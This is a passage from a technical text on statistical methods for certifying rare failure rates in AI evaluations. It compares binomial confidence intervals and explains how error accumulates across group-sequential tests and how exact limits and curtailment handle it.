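| Wilson | 4.5% to 14.4% | 0 to 8.0% |
| Agresti-Coull | 4.4% to 14.6% | 0 to 9.6% |
| Jeffreys | 4.3% to 14.1% | 0 to 5.5% |
| Mid-P | 4.2% to 14.1% | 0 to 6.6% |

### Two-sided intervals at low failure rates

In the Poisson approximation every limit is a number divided by n, so the figures below hold for any large test.

The Wald interval is the first to lose coverage as failures become rarer. When a test has no failures, the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses every positive rate. With n trials and a true failure rate p, this happens with probability of about $e^{-np}$. That is 37% when one failure is expected, so coverage is then at most about 63%. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, report coverage of 45.2% for p = 0.1% and about 600 trials.

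The Wald interval's coverage does not improve steadily as trials are added. For p = 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that the interval covers the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The extra trial lowers the upper limit after one failure, about 2.958/n, to just below the true rate. The interval therefore no longer covers the true rate in tests with exactly one failure, which make up 15% of tests at this rate. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when at least five failures are expected, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still drop to 87.5% or lower under this rule, even in very large samples.

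The Wilson interval performs much better, but its lower limit can be too high when failures are few. In the Poisson approximation, its lower limit after one failure is 0.1765/n. If the true rate is just below this, every test with at least one failure gives an interval wholly above the true rate. Such tests occur 16% of the time, so coverage falls to 83.8% however large n is. The exact lower limit after one failure is only 0.025/n. After a test with no failures, the upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is 3.84/n, slightly more cautious than the exact interval's 3.69/n.

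Brown and colleagues proposed repairs for these dips. For the Wilson interval, they replace the lower limits after one, two or three failures with one-sided Poisson limits, which lowers the limit after one failure from 0.1765/n to 0.051/n. The Jeffreys interval's coverage dips to about 90% when the true rate is just above 2.51/n, its upper limit after a test with no failures. They replace that limit with the exact interval's, so the repaired Jeffreys interval is identical to the exact one when there are no failures.

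### Upper bounds after a clean test

After n trials with no failures, the exact one-sided 95% bound is 3.00/n. The mid-P bound is the value of p that solves $\tfrac12e^{-np}=0.05$. The Wilson bound is about z²/n, and the Jeffreys bound is half the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, divided by n.

If the true rate lies just above the upper bound for k failures, the interval excludes it whenever k or fewer failures occur. The table gives the probability that this happens.

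| Method | Bound after no failures | Miss just above the bound for 0 failures | Same, 1 failure | Same, 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull | 3.27/n | 3.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Exact | 3.00/n | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 2.71/n | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Mid-P | 2.30/n | 10.0% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Jeffreys | 1.92/n | 14.7% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Wald | 0 | up to 100% | 25.9% | 19.4% |

Brown and colleagues also give a shortcut for the mid-P limit, the average of two beta quantiles. This average does not solve the mid-P equation, and after a test with no failures it would give 1.50/n instead of 2.30/n. Software for the method should therefore solve the equation itself.

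The differences are large enough to change a published claim. If a system has no failures on AdvBench, the 95% Jeffreys bound is 0.37%, while the exact 95% bound is 0.57%. For a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the Jeffreys bound would cut the zero-failure test from 2,995 trials to about 1,920, but a system exactly at the tolerated rate would pass the shorter test nearly 15% of the time. After a test with no failures, the 95% Jeffreys bound equals the exact bound at 85.3% confidence, and the 95% mid-P bound equals the exact bound at 90%. An evaluator who can't run 2,995 trials could run 2,302 and report an exact bound at 90% confidence, rather than report the same bound as 95% mid-P.

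The exact bound, by contrast, covers the true rate more often than the stated 95% when a system is very safe. Its lowest possible value, for zero failures, is 3.00/n, so it covers any true rate below that 100% of the time. Every method in the table except Wald's also has 100% coverage below its own lowest bound. The smaller this region is, the more coverage drops at its edge.

Lowering the one-sided exact upper bound breaks its 95% coverage guarantee. Suppose another method's bounds never fall as failures increase, and its bound after k failures is lower than the exact one. If the true rate lies between the two bounds, the other method misses it whenever k or fewer failures occur, which happens more than 5% of the time because the rate is below the exact bound. The complaint that exact intervals are longer than necessary therefore applies only to two-sided intervals.

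### Shorter intervals that keep the guarantee

If fewer than 3.69 failures are expected, the upper end of a two-sided 95% exact interval is always above the true rate. The interval can then miss the true rate only when its lower end is too high, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, so coverage is at least 97.5%. Several methods shorten the interval by using the other 2.5% of permitted error.

For each candidate rate p, these methods all start by choosing a set of acceptable counts with a total probability of at least 95%. The interval after k failures consists of the rates whose sets include k. The Clopper-Pearson method chooses each set by leaving a probability of at most 2.5% in each tail. Sterne's 1954 method instead adds counts from most to least probable until the total reaches 95%, which uses as few counts as possible. The accepted rates sometimes don't form a single interval. Schilling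 and Doi give an example with 20 trials and 90% confidence in *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure*. After no failures, Sterne's method accepts rates up to 12.7% and from 14.1% to 14.7%, but rejects those in between.

Blyth and Still (1983) changed the choice of sets to avoid such gaps, and Casella (1986) identified all the gap-free methods whose intervals have the smallest possible average length. Commercial software offers one of these as the Blyth-Still-Casella interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out a flaw in this method, which is that the 90% interval need not lie inside the 95% interval for the same data.

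Blaker (2000) avoided this problem with a different test. For a candidate rate p, the tail probability of a count is the probability of that many failures or more, or of that many or fewer, whichever is smaller. Blaker's interval contains p if the counts with a tail probability no larger than that of the observed count have a total probability above 5%. The interval never extends beyond the Clopper-Pearson interval, but it too can have gaps.

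These defects seldom matter in practice. Schilling and Doi compared intervals at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence for up to 100 trials and found that every Blyth-Still-Casella interval lay inside the one at the next higher level. Blaker's intervals were at most 0.62% longer on average than the shortest possible. Either method is a reasonable replacement for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

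Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger samples. In their view, a 95% interval should cover the true rate about 95% of the time, sometimes more and sometimes less. Most statistical models are only approximately true, so guaranteeing at least 95% coverage implies more precision than the model usually has. Agresti and Coull, who had argued in 1998 that approximate intervals are better than exact ones, agreed in a published comment. They proposed an interval based on the mid-P principle as a practical standard.

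Other commentators objected. Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta argued that too much coverage does less harm than too little, and that computers had made the simplicity of a formula irrelevant. They also doubted that guaranteeing coverage makes intervals much longer. With 25 trials, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, which guarantees coverage, had a shorter expected length than Wilson's for rates below 10%, and was at most 0.025 longer than the Jeffreys interval at any rate. Brown and colleagues replied that intervals with guaranteed coverage could still be 8% to 10% longer than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval.

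In Schilling and Doi's figures for 20 trials, the Wilson interval covers the true rate 95.3% of the time on average, but only 83.7% at its worst. The Jeffreys interval averages 95.1%, with a minimum of 89.3%. Schilling and Doi suggest that an organisation that computes many intervals can rely on the average, while someone who needs a single interval may prefer guaranteed minimum coverage. They want anyone who uses an approximate method to report its minimum coverage as well.

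These averages give equal weight to every rate between 0 and 1. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a method could perform badly on all of them with little effect on the average. A fairer test for rare failures averages over rates that give between 0 and 10 expected failures. Under the Poisson approximation, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys bound misses the true rate an average of 4.5% of the time over this range, and the exact bound misses it 2.1% of the time. The case for the Jeffreys bound therefore still holds at low rates, if average coverage is what matters.

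In certification, the smallest zero-failure test puts the tolerated rate p0 just above the bound for zero failures, where coverage is lowest. A system whose true failure rate is exactly p0 then passes with the full 14.7% probability in the table, however good the bound's coverage is at other rates.

A coverage guarantee holds only if the binomial model does. Collecting several responses to one prompt, for example, can reduce the coverage of every interval in this section, including the exact one. The fact that models are only approximate is also an argument against the shorter intervals, because an approximate interval adds a second source of error.

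### The cost of the guarantee

Thulin, in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated how much longer the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is than the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals. In large samples the difference in expected length is about 1/n, whatever the failure rate or confidence level. For small p, all these intervals have a length of roughly $2z\sqrt{np}/n$, so at 95% confidence the relative increase is about

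$$\frac{1}{3.92\sqrt{np}}.$$

This is 8% with 10 expected failures and 2.6% with 100. With only one or two expected failures, the approximation is no longer reliable.

The extra length can also be expressed as extra trials. If the evaluator expects a rate of $p_0$, the exact interval has an expected length of d when n satisfies

$$\frac{2z\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}{\sqrt n}+\frac1n=d.$$

In this formula $p_0$ is a guess used for planning, not a tolerated rate. For a guess of 5% and an interval 5 percentage points long, the formula gives 331 trials, and a full numerical calculation gives 329. Without the 1/n term, the formula would give 292. The guarantee therefore requires about 40 more trials, or roughly 2/d more in general. Schilling and Doi obtain a similar figure for the shortest guaranteed intervals. With 50 trials, an adjusted version whose coverage is 95% only on average is 4.7% shorter. Shortening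 the guaranteed interval by that much would take about 10% more data.

### Describing a rate and certifying a limit

To describe a failure rate, an evaluator needs an interval that is narrow compared with the rate. A margin of 0.04 percentage points is precise for a rate of 10% but useless for one in a million, because the interval would run from zero to 400 times the true rate. McGrath and Burke therefore measure the margin of error, half the length of the interval, as a fraction of the true rate p. They recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%.

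When there are enough failures to describe a rate usefully by this standard, the choice between intervals matters much less. At a rate of 0.1% with 17,000 trials, or 17 expected failures, the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and exact intervals all had relative margins between 47% and 50% and coverage between 94.7% and 95.9%.

McGrath and Burke also report that a relative margin of 40% at p = 0.1% takes about 24,000 trials with the Wald interval, 25,000 with Wilson's and 34,000 with the exact one. The last figure probably overstates how many trials the exact interval needs. In their calculations of expected length, 25 expected failures give the exact interval a relative margin of 41% and Wilson's 40%, and about 6% more trials would close that gap. The 34,000 seems to come from applying the 40% margin to the upper side of the interval, which is longer than the lower side. After 34 failures, the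 exact interval extends 40% above the estimate but only 31% below it.

Another comparison was based on the sample size beyond which coverage stays within two percentage points of 95% and the relative margin of error stays within 75%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the Wilson interval needed 7,500 trials, Agresti-Coull 12,000, the exact interval 17,000 and Wald 28,000. This favours Wilson for estimating a rate. But the criterion counts coverage above 97% against the exact interval, even though such high coverage is not a fault when certifying that a rate is below a limit.

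Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit also takes far less data than estimating the rate. An evaluator can certify a rate below 0.1% after 2,995 trials without a failure, but those trials give no lower limit above zero, and the evaluator still can't tell whether the true rate is one in 2,000 or one in a million. A report can serve both purposes by giving a one-sided exact bound for the decision and a Wilson or mid-P interval for the description, provided the evaluator chooses both before the test.

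### Small language-model evaluations

Many published language-model evaluations still use the Wald interval, often naming it after the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies its normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

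This experiment understates the problem for rare failures because only about one in 100 of the simulated models would have a failure rate below 1%. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has one expected failure in 100 questions, and the Wald interval covers its true rate about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations for models that they expected to do very well or very badly. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as the Wald interval, but the Wald interval covers poorly when the true rate is near 0% or 100%.

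Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely before the test. But the uniform prior gives almost the same upper bound as the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method. For k failures in n trials, the Bayesian bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for k failures in n + 1 trials. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the Bayesian bound is 0.2988% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.2991%.

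The supplied code takes the middle 95% of the Bayesian posterior, so after 1,000 trials with no failures its interval starts at 0.0025% instead of zero. If the true rate is one in a million, the interval misses it in practically every test, because even a test with no failures gives a lower limit above that rate. Evaluators who use this method for rare failures should set the lower limit to zero when they observe no failures, as Brown and colleagues do with the Jeffreys interval, or report only the one-sided upper bound.

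## Group-sequential tests: planned looks at accumulating results

An evaluator who wants to certify a failure rate below 0.1% can plan 3,000 trials and allow no failures. If one trial fails, the evaluator might run another 1,750, because one failure in 4,750 trials would also have been good enough. If a second trial fails, the evaluator might continue to 6,300 trials, where two failures would still give an exact upper bound below 0.1%. Each of these three tests alone has about a 5% probability of falsely certifying a system whose failure rate is 0.1%. Used one after another, they have a 9.4% probability of doing so, because the system gets three chances to pass.

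A group-sequential test avoids this by setting a stricter limit at each planned look, so that the total false-certification probability stays within 5%.

### How the error adds up

Take a system that fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 0.1%. It passes at 3,000 trials if it has no failures, which has a probability of 5.0%. To pass at 4,750 instead, it needs exactly one failure in the first 3,000 trials (14.9%) and none in the next 1,750 (17.4%), which gives 2.6%. To pass at 6,300, it needs exactly two failures, the earlier one within the first 3,000 trials and the later one within the first 4,750. That adds 1.8%, and the total is

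$$5.0\%+2.6\%+1.8\%=9.4\%.$$

In the Poisson approximation, the same sum works for any three looks that allow 0, 1 and 2 failures. If $\mu_j=n_jp_0$ is the number of failures expected by look j at the tolerated rate, the false-certification probability is

$$e^{-\mu_1}+\mu_1e^{-\mu_2}+\mu_1\left(\mu_2-\frac{\mu_1}{2}\right)e^{-\mu_3}.$$

A fourth look at 7,752 trials, allowing three failures, would raise the total error to 10.7%. The increases get smaller, but Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, note that the total error approaches 100% as looks are added if every look uses the same uncorrected level. In their example of a clinical trial with 1,000 patients and a nominal error of 5%, the total error is 8% with two looks, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 39% with a look after every patient. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*,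 simulated a trial with 20 looks and a target error rate of 2.5%, and uncorrected methods had error rates of 13% to 15%.

### Whether the evaluator's plan should matter

Suppose two evaluators each observe two failures in 6,300 trials. One planned to run all 6,300, while the other had hoped to stop at 3,000. Only the first may certify at the 5% level, even though their data are the same. Many Bayesian statisticians find this absurd. By the likelihood principle, the evidence about p depends only on the observed data, not on what an evaluator would have done if the results had been different. A posterior distribution follows this principle because it depends on the prior, k and n, but not on the reason for stopping.

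Bayesians also answer the objection that an evaluator could keep sampling until the posterior looks good. If the posterior probability that a system is acceptable is now 94%, its expected value after the next trial is still 94%. More data could raise or lower it, so the evaluator cannot count on reaching 95%.

This defence requires a prior that matches the systems being tested. Zhou and Ji simulated many clinical trials whose true effects varied, and declared success whenever the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. When the prior matched the spread of true effects, at most about 5% of declared successes were false, however many looks there were. When the prior was 100 times too wide, the share of false successes rose from 0.9% with one look to 22.5% with 1,000 looks.

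An evaluator who starts from a uniform prior, and certifies a system once the posterior probability of a failure rate below 0.1% reaches 95%, follows almost exactly the three-look rule above. Describing that rule as Bayesian doesn't change its false-certification probability, which is 9.4%. If 900 of 1,000 systems fail at a rate of 0.1% and the rest at 0.02%, nearly half of the certificates issued under this rule are wrong, compared with a third under a single test of 6,294 trials that allows two failures.

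Zhou and Ji conclude that the likelihood principle is about evidence and does not settle how to make decisions. A regulator applies the same rule to many products, so it has reason to care how often the rule lets bad ones through. The same reasoning applies to certification, where the evaluator promises a limit on wrong passes and so must count every opportunity to pass.

### Dividing the error among the looks

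A group-sequential test has K looks, after $n_1<n_2<\dots<n_K$ trials. The classical designs compare a standardised statistic with a limit at each look:

$$Z_j=\frac{k_j-n_jp_0}{\sqrt{n_jp_0(1-p_0)}},\qquad\text{certify if }Z_j\le -c_j.$$

Here $k_j$ is the number of failures so far, and $Z_j$ is how many standard deviations $k_j$ lies from the number expected at the tolerated rate. A test with one look and 5% error uses the limit c = 1.645. With several looks, the limits must be larger to keep the total error at 5%, and many sets of limits do this.

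In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same limit at every look. Two years later O'Brien and Fleming proposed limits that start high and fall,

$$c_j=c\sqrt{K/j},$$

with the constant c chosen to make the total error correct. For five equally spaced looks and a total of 5%, Zhou and Ji give the following limits. The percentages show what the error at each look would be if it were the only one.

| Look | Pocock limit | Error taken alone | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Error taken alone |
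|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.7% | 3.92 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 1.7% | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.7% | 2.26 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.12 | 1.7% | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.12 | 1.7% | 1.75 | 4.0% |

Pocock's limits make early stopping easier, but the limit at the last look is then much stricter than 1.645. The O'Brien-Fleming limits prevent most early stopping, but their final test is almost as lenient as a single test. In Zhou and Ji's comparison, O'Brien-Fleming had the highest power and the largest average sample of all the designs, while Pocock's limits were among the lowest in both.

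Both procedures assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. Error spending removes this restriction. Slud and Wei suggested in 1982 that the designer should first decide how much of the total error to use at each look, and then work out the limits. Lan and DeMets turned this into a function a(u), which gives the error the test may have used by the time it has completed a fraction u of its maximum number of trials. The function starts at a(0) = 0 and ends at a(1) = α. Two of the usual choices are

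$$a(u)=\alpha\ln\bigl(1+(e-1)u\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a(u)=2-2\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt u}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for α = 5%. The function with the logarithm gives limits close to Pocock's, and the other gives limits close to those of O'Brien and Fleming.

With a spending function, the evaluator can move a look for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a computer being unavailable or a batch of runs finishing early. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states that the timing of the looks must be independent of the observed data. An evaluator who postpones the next look because they saw one failure violates this condition.

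### Why the normal approximation fails for rare failures

The limits in the table assume that $Z_j$ follows a normal distribution. With few failures it is far from normal. If there are none at all, the statistic is

$$Z=-\sqrt{\frac{np_0}{1-p_0}}\approx-\sqrt{np_0},$$

so it depends only on the number of trials. It reaches −1.645 when $np_0$ is 2.706, which for a tolerated rate of 0.1% means about 2,706 trials. A system exactly at the tolerated rate gets through that many trials without a failure 6.7% of the time, although the nominal error is 5%. This is the same shortfall as in the one-sided Wilson bound, which relies on the same approximation.

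Further out in the tail, the approximation errs in the other direction. The first O'Brien-Fleming limit of 3.92 would require about 15,400 trials without a failure. For a system at the tolerated rate, the normal approximation gives this result a probability of 1 in 23,000, but the true probability is less than 1 in 4 million. About 10,000 trials without a failure would be enough to bring the true probability down to 1 in 23,000. An evaluator who takes limits from standard tables may therefore certify a system too easily at one look and require thousands of unnecessary trials at another.

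Inao and Yokota (2023), in *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint*, found the same problem in small cancer trials. They simulated an O'Brien-Fleming design that used a statistic of this form and analyzed the accumulated results after each patient. In some scenarios its error rate was so far above the nominal level that they excluded the design from their comparison of sample sizes.

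### The exact calculation

The remedy is to work with the failure counts directly. A computer can calculate the probability of every count at each look, excluding runs that have already stopped. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* (Gandy, 2018) uses this method to decide whether a simulated probability lies above or below a threshold, checking after every draw. *seMCD* (Gnettner, Kirch and Nieto-Reyes, 2025) adopts Gandy's limits for another simulation problem. For certification, only the lower limit matters, and a few looks are enough.

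Let $b(m;n)$ be the binomial probability of m failures in n trials at the tolerated rate $p_0$, and let $q_j(k)$ be the probability that the test reaches look j with k failures in total. The calculation has four steps.

1. At the first look, set $q_1(k)=b(k;n_1)$.
2. Choose the limit $c_1$ as the largest whole number for which the probability of $c_1$ or fewer failures is within the error allowed so far. If even zero failures would exceed the allowance, the test cannot certify at this look.
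3. Remove the counts up to $c_1$, because those tests have stopped, and carry the others forward to the next look:

$$q_2(k)=\sum_{i=c_1+1}^{k}q_1(i)\,b(k-i;\,n_2-n_1).$$

4. Choose $c_2$ so that the error already spent, plus the probability of reaching the second look with $c_2$ or fewer failures, is within the new allowance. Repeat until the last look.

The probabilities of stopping with certification at each look, computed at $p_0$, add up to the exact false-certification probability at $p_0$. This probability is lower for any system with a higher failure rate. If we reuse the random numbers from the derivation of the exact interval, raising $p$ can only turn successes into failures, so a sequence that does not pass at $p_0$ cannot pass at a higher rate.

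Suppose a test has looks at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 trials, with $p_0$ = 0.1% and a total error allowance of 5%. The Pocock-type function allows an error of 3.1% by the first look. If the true failure rate is $p_0$, the probability of no failures in 4,000 trials is 1.8% and the probability of exactly one is 7.3%, so the limit at the first look is zero failures.

The test continues if there has been one failure (probability 7.3%), two failures (14.6%) or more. In the next 2,000 trials, the probability of no further failures is 13.5% and of exactly one is 27.1%. The probability of reaching 6,000 trials with one failure is 7.3% × 13.5%, or 1.0%. The probability of reaching 6,000 trials with two failures is 4.0%, counting both the case where two have already occurred and no more follow and the case where one has occurred and one more follows. Allowing one failure at 6,000 trials brings the total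 error to 2.8%, within the allowance of 4.1%, but allowing two would bring it to 6.8%. Allowing two failures at 8,000 trials adds another 0.5 percentage points.

The table compares this plan with the one that results from the O'Brien-Fleming-type function. All errors are cumulative.

| Trials | Pocock-type allowance | Failures allowed | Error spent | O'Brien-Fleming-type allowance | Failures allowed | Error spent |
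|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.10% | 0 | 1.83% | 0.56% | cannot certify | 0 |
| 6,000 | 4.14% | 1 | 2.82% | 2.36% | 1 | 1.73% |
| 8,000 | 5.00% | 2 | 3.35% | 5.00% | 3 | 4.75% |

With three looks and only a few failures, the choice of spending sequence determines whether the test can stop at 4,000 trials and whether the system can still pass after a third failure. Gandy reports from a small study that the choice had little effect, but that study concerned tests without a maximum length, which can run for thousands of draws with a check after each one.

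### How many trials the looks save

Consider a system with a failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the tolerated rate. Under the plan that allows 0, 1 and 2 failures at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 trials, it has a 45% chance of passing at the first look, 24% at the second and 13% at the third, or 82% in total. The test takes 5,721 trials on average. A fixed plan of 6,294 trials that allows two failures gives the system an 87% chance of passing. The looks therefore reduce the average number of trials by 9%, but they make a good system more likely to fail certification.

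Even that comparison makes the plan look better than it is. A shorter fixed test, with 4,742 trials and one failure allowed, passes the same system 75% of the time. A power of 82% for 5,721 trials is about what one would expect from a fixed test of intermediate length if it could allow a fractional number of failures.

The plan does poorly because its total error is only 3.35%, when 5% is allowed. The limit on failures must be a whole number, and raising it from two to three at 8,000 trials would increase the total error to 5.6%. The evaluator can instead change the timing of a look slightly, which may be enough to allow one more failure. If the last look comes at 8,300 trials, the test can allow three failures there with a total error just under 5%. A system with a failure rate of 0.02% then passes 92% of the time.

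Another way to use the spare error is to keep the limits at 0, 1 and 2 and schedule all three looks earlier, until the total error reaches 5%. This puts the looks at about 3,660, 5,490 and 7,320 trials.

| Looks (trials) | Failures allowed | False certification at a rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at 0.02% | Average trials at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,294 only | 2 | 5.0% | 87% | 6,294 |
| 7,752 only | 3 | 5.0% | 93% | 7,752 |
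| 4,000 / 6,000 / 8,000 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 3.4% | 82% | 5,721 |
| 4,000 / 6,000 / 8,000 | none / 1 / 3 | 4.7% | 92% | 6,675 |
| 3,660 / 5,490 / 7,320 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 5.0% | 85% | 5,113 |
| 4,000 / 6,000 / 8,300 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 5.0% | 92% | 5,814 |

With the last look at 8,300 trials, the sequential test has nearly the same power as the fixed plan of 7,752 trials and takes 25% fewer trials on average. But the evaluator must be able to pay for all 8,300, because the error calculation assumes that a test that hasn't stopped will continue to the last look before the evaluator applies the last limit. Stopping earlier for lack of money is harmless only if the system then does not pass.

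The savings also depend on the true failure rate. At 0.01%, a tenth of the tolerated rate, even the wasteful plan with looks at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 trials passes a system 96% of the time and takes 4,880 trials on average. The fixed plan of 6,294 trials passes it 97% of the time. No design can shorten the test much further for a very safe system, because certifying at 5% error takes at least 2,995 trials. A look at 2,995 would use up the whole 5% allowance, so a system with one early failure could not pass at a later look.

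### Stopping when the result is settled

The averages so far assume that a test continues to the last look unless it certifies the system earlier. But under the plan that allows 0, 1 and 2 failures, a system can no longer pass after its third failure, so the remaining trials cannot change the decision. Stopping at that point is called curtailment, and it changes neither the false-certification probability nor the power.

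Curtailment saves the most trials for systems with high failure rates. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it reduces the plan's average from 7,907 trials to 2,920. At 0.02%, the average falls from 5,721 to 5,204. Curtailment also shortens fixed plans. The fixed plan of 6,294 trials then takes about 2,935 on average at a rate of 0.1% and 6,040 at 0.02%.

Inao and Yokota built a complete design on this idea for trials of cancer drugs, where the outcome is whether a patient's tumour responds. The investigators fix a number of responders u and a maximum number of patients K. They declare the drug effective as soon as the uth patient responds, and give up as soon as the remaining patients are too few to reach u. The probability that the uth response comes from patient m, if each patient responds with probability p, is the negative binomial probability

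$$\binom{m-1}{u-1}p^u(1-p)^{m-u}.$$

Summing this from m = u to K gives the error when p is the response rate of an ineffective drug, and the power when p is the hoped-for rate. For example, distinguishing a rate of 35% from one of 10% with 2.5% error and 80% power requires six responders among at most 22 patients. The trial stops without success if none of the first 17 responds.

In their comparison, this design never needed a larger maximum sample than a fixed design, and sometimes needed a smaller one. Testing after each patient gives the same error rate as a single test at K patients, because reaching u responders within K patients is the same event as having at least u responders among all K. Inao and Yokota attribute the smaller maximum to the fixed design's more cautious sample-size rule, which requires that every larger sample also have enough power.

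When failures are rare, curtailment can shorten a failing test much more than a passing one. The fixed plan of 6,294 trials allows two failures, so a pass requires 6,292 clean trials, which correspond to responders in a clinical study. A pass can therefore be settled at most two trials before the end, while a third failure can settle a fail thousands of trials earlier.

To certify early enough to be useful, the evaluator has to accept a pass that is likely but not yet certain. Lan and colleagues proposed such a rule, stochastic curtailment, in 1982. At any time, the evaluator may calculate the probability that the full test would end in a pass, assuming that the true rate is exactly $p_0$ from then on. If this probability exceeds a chosen value γ, the evaluator stops and certifies. Zhou and Ji bound the total error by η/γ, where η is the error of the full test. The bound holds for any number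 of looks, at any times.

For a total error of 5%, the evaluator could choose γ = 0.8 and a full test with an error of 4%, such as 6,600 trials with two failures allowed. The system then passes after about 5,065 trials with no failures, 5,776 with one failure or 6,377 with two failures. Zhou and Ji describe limits of this kind as typically conservative, but here the actual error is almost exactly 5%. Each clean trial raises the probability of a final pass very slightly, so that probability is barely above 0.8 when the test stops. A system with a failure rate of 0.02% passes 87% of the time, after 5,709 trials on average without curtailment for failing systems. The fixed plan of 6,294 trials has the same power, but this test uses 9% fewer trials on average and its maximum is only 83 trials longer.

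### Certifying and condemning

A third failure rules out a pass under the three-look plan, but it is not enough by itself to condemn the system, which means concluding that p is above $p_0$. That conclusion needs its own limit on error. If the evaluator plans to condemn a system only when a third failure occurs within the first 817 trials, a system at the tolerated rate has a 5% chance of being condemned, and a safer system has a smaller chance.

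Under this combination of rules, a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% is neither certified nor condemned about 92% of the time. At 0.5%, five times the tolerated rate, 77% of systems are condemned and nearly all the rest get no verdict. *Binomial SPRT*, a guide to monitoring adverse events in clinical trials using limits for both a safe and a high rate, also warns of a fairly high chance of an indeterminate outcome. In its example, this chance falls when the true rate is below 4% or above 10%.

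Stopping a test early to reject a system, or abandoning the test, cannot increase the false-certification probability, because it only removes opportunities to pass. It can lower power, since some good systems start badly and would have recovered. Some designers use the removed opportunities to justify more lenient certification limits. The evaluator must then follow the early-stopping rule. If a developer persuades the evaluator to continue, the false-certification probability can exceed the stated level. It is safer to leave these early stops out of the error calculation, because the evaluator can then override them without breaking the guarantee.

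The two kinds of stopping also differ when trials are still running. Agent runs can take hours, so many may be unfinished at the time of a look. *Binomial SPRT* points out that investigators can declare a high rate even if they have counted incomplete cases as safe, because further results can only add adverse events. Counting unfinished runs as safe would be wrong for certification, because those runs may still fail. Leaving them out can also mislead if failures tend to occur in long runs. The evaluator should define each look by a fixed list of runs and wait until all of them finish.

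### Choosing the best limits

Pocock's limits, the O'Brien-Fleming limits and the usual spending functions all control the error, but they were not derived by minimising the length of the test. For failure counts, the best plan can be calculated because there are only finitely many combinations of look and count. If the unknowns are the probabilities of stopping at each combination, the error, the power and the average number of trials are all weighted sums of them. Minimising one of these sums while restricting the others is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly.

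Silva, Kulldorff and Yih (2020), in *Optimal alpha spending for sequential analysis with binomial data*, derived spending functions that minimise the expected time until a test detects a problem, for a given error and power. They also covered cases where the maximum or expected sample size is limited. Their work grew out of safety monitoring, where the aim is usually to detect an excess of adverse events quickly. Silva and Kulldorff (2026) maintain free software that calculates exact limits for binomial and Poisson data without needing the group sizes in advance. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) instead applies a Bayesian test, which needs no spending function, to the same kind of data.

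The linear programme no longer works for continuous measurements, because they have infinitely many possible results. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ham, Jasin and Zhao, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with simulated ones. The method generates many sequences of test results under the hypothesis to be rejected and under the alternative. Binary variables record whether each sequence crosses a limit, and a solver finds the limits that minimise the average sample size while meeting the error and power requirements. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the expected sample size by 5% to 10% compared with the Pocock and Lan-DeMets limits, and by 25% to 35% compared with O'Brien-Fleming.

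The best limits typically spent most of the error early, which agrees with the plans for rare failures above. The plan with looks at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,300 trials spends 1.8% at the first look, while the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan spends nothing there. Both have a power of 92%, but the first plan needs 13% fewer trials on average. The percentages Ham and colleagues report may not carry over to rare failures, because their method is for continuous statistics. For binary outcomes they refer to Silva and colleagues. With rare failures, whole-number limits and the minimum of 2,995 trials also restrict how much error a test can spend early.

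A plan is optimal only for the failure rate it was designed for. If the evaluator optimises for 0.02% and the system's true rate is 0.05%, most tests will run long and many will fail to certify the system. The evaluator therefore benefits from calculating the power and average length at several rates before choosing a plan. With so few counts to track, a short program can do this for hundreds of candidate plans.

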